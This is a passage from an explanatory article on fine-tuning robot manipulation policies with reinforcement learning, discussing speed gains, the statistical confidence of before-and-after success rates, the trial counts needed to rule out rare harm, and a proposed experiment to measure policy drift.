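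The robots also changed how they did the tasks. An imitation policy that used ordinary camera images needed 1,266 control steps on average to fold a box, while the one-step RL-100 policy needed 832. In the block-pushing task, RL-100 completed 20 successful attempts in the time the expert who recorded the demonstrations took to complete 17. This drift in outcomes was intentional, since the reward penalized time. The comparisons don't show whether the faster robots pressed harder on objects.

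Several policies also handled conditions absent from training. Pouring water instead of nuts succeeded in 90% of trials, and pushing the block among unfamiliar objects succeeded in 80%. When people pulled on objects or otherwise interfered, success averaged 96% across five tests. These results suggest that the policies had not simply memorized a narrow path, though they don't show how close the recoveries were to the demonstrations.

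The team left one policy untested for safety reasons. When the arm was removing an orange, its commanded position could jump abruptly between pushing and grasping. The demonstrations already contained this jump, and the faster one-step policy made it worse.

### Faster work with π*0.6

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, tested its later model π*0.6 on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It trained the model with RECAP, using a reward that depends on success and the time taken. Amin and colleagues report that, on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

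An increase that large implies that the robot's attempts became shorter as well as more reliable. If the success rate rose from 80% to 90%, halving the failure rate, but attempts took just as long, completions per hour would increase by only 12.5%. Doubling them would also require the average attempt to become 44% shorter. The robot could save that time by pausing less and missing fewer grasps, or by moving faster, and these have different implications for safety.

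### How certain the improvements are

The before-and-after comparisons differ greatly in how much confidence they justify. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least this large if fine-tuning had no effect, using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts:

| Trial | Before | After | 95% interval for success afterward | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
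| DSRL, cube in bowl | 2/10 | 9/10 | 55% to 99.7% | 0.005 |
| DSRL, toaster | 5/20 | 18/20 | 68% to 99% | below 0.001 |
| DSRL, spoon | 15/20 | 19/20 | 75% to 99.9% | 0.18 |
| LP-DS, cube | 18/40 | 33/40 | 67% to 93% | 0.001 |
| LP-DS, mug | 11/20 | 17/20 | 62% to 97% | 0.08 |
| RL-100, box folding | 24/50 | 50/50 | 93% to 100% | below 0.001 |

The large improvements are convincing even with 10 or 20 trials. The spoon and mug results also show improvement, but neither is conclusive by itself. For RL-100, "before" means the separate imitation baseline.

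These calculations treat every trial as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Trials of one policy show how reliable that policy is, but training again might produce a better or worse one. Suppose a team trains three policies and tests each 40 times, and 5% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between training runs. The 120 trials carry about as much information as 41 independent ones.

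### Ruling out rare harm

Showing that a robot seldom does harm takes far more trials than showing that it usually succeeds. If the true rate of harmful events is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a harmful event | Highest rate not ruled out |
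|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A robot that harmed nothing in 20 trials could still do harm in about one attempt in seven. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without harm, or 473 if harm occurs in one of them. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because at that rate a household robot that did 30 tasks a day would cause harm about twice a week.

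RL-100's 250 towel folds would come close to the 1% standard if "harm" meant failing to fold the towel, but a robot can knock hard against the table and still complete the fold. Showing that no harm occurred requires defining harmful events in advance and checking every trial for them, including the successful ones. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so a thousand trials without a child in the room give little information about how the robot behaves near a child.

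Comparing two policies also takes many trials. If one causes harm in 5% of attempts and the other in 15%, a team would need about 140 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Continuous measurements can reduce the number needed. If peak contact force has a standard deviation of 5 N across attempts, about 17 trials of each policy give the same chance of detecting a 5 N difference in the average.

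### A trial designed to measure drift

To learn how drift affects a physical robot, a team could fine-tune one pretrained policy on the same reward with no drift limit, a loose limit and a tight limit. Three training runs per condition, with 40 trials per run, would take 360 trials, and testing the pretrained policy would take another 120. At three minutes each, including resets, the 480 trials would take 24 hours of robot time. For comparison, RL-100's online training alone took 39.5 hours across its tasks.

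At each decision, the robot would record its observation, the starting noise and the action chunk that the policy generated. It would also record the actual joint positions, the contact forces and the command that reached the motors, which a safety filter may have changed. The team could then calculate most measures of drift without running the robot again.

Path KL would work for DPPO, but a measure for comparing methods also has to cover steering and residual correction. Steering leaves the denoising network unchanged, so comparing the old and new networks would show no drift. If the steered policy always takes the same action for a given observation, the KL divergence between the new and old action distributions is infinite, even if that action is ordinary.

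A simpler test is to check whether each executed chunk resembles what the pretrained policy would have done. The team would draw 200 chunks from the pretrained policy using the recorded observation, add the executed chunk, and measure the distance from each of the 201 chunks to its nearest neighbor. An ordinary draw from the pretrained policy would be among the 10 most isolated chunks only about 5% of the time. If the executed chunk were among those 10 in 40% of decisions, the fine-tuned policy would clearly be taking unusual actions. This test can't detect a policy that always takes the same common route, so the team would also have to record which route or grasp the robot used in each trial.

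Measuring drift in visited states requires a separate comparison with demonstrations held out from training. The team could measure the distance from each held-out state to the nearest training state and set a threshold that 95% of these distances fall below. The share of the robot's own states whose distances exceed that threshold would show how often it entered unfamiliar situations. Joint and object positions would usually be a better basis for these distances than camera images, because distances between images can mostly reflect lighting.

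The person running the trials shouldn't know which policy is active, as in the furniture experiment, and every policy should face the same starting positions in random order. If the operator has to stop an attempt, they should record it separately from harmless timeouts and note what the robot was about to do.
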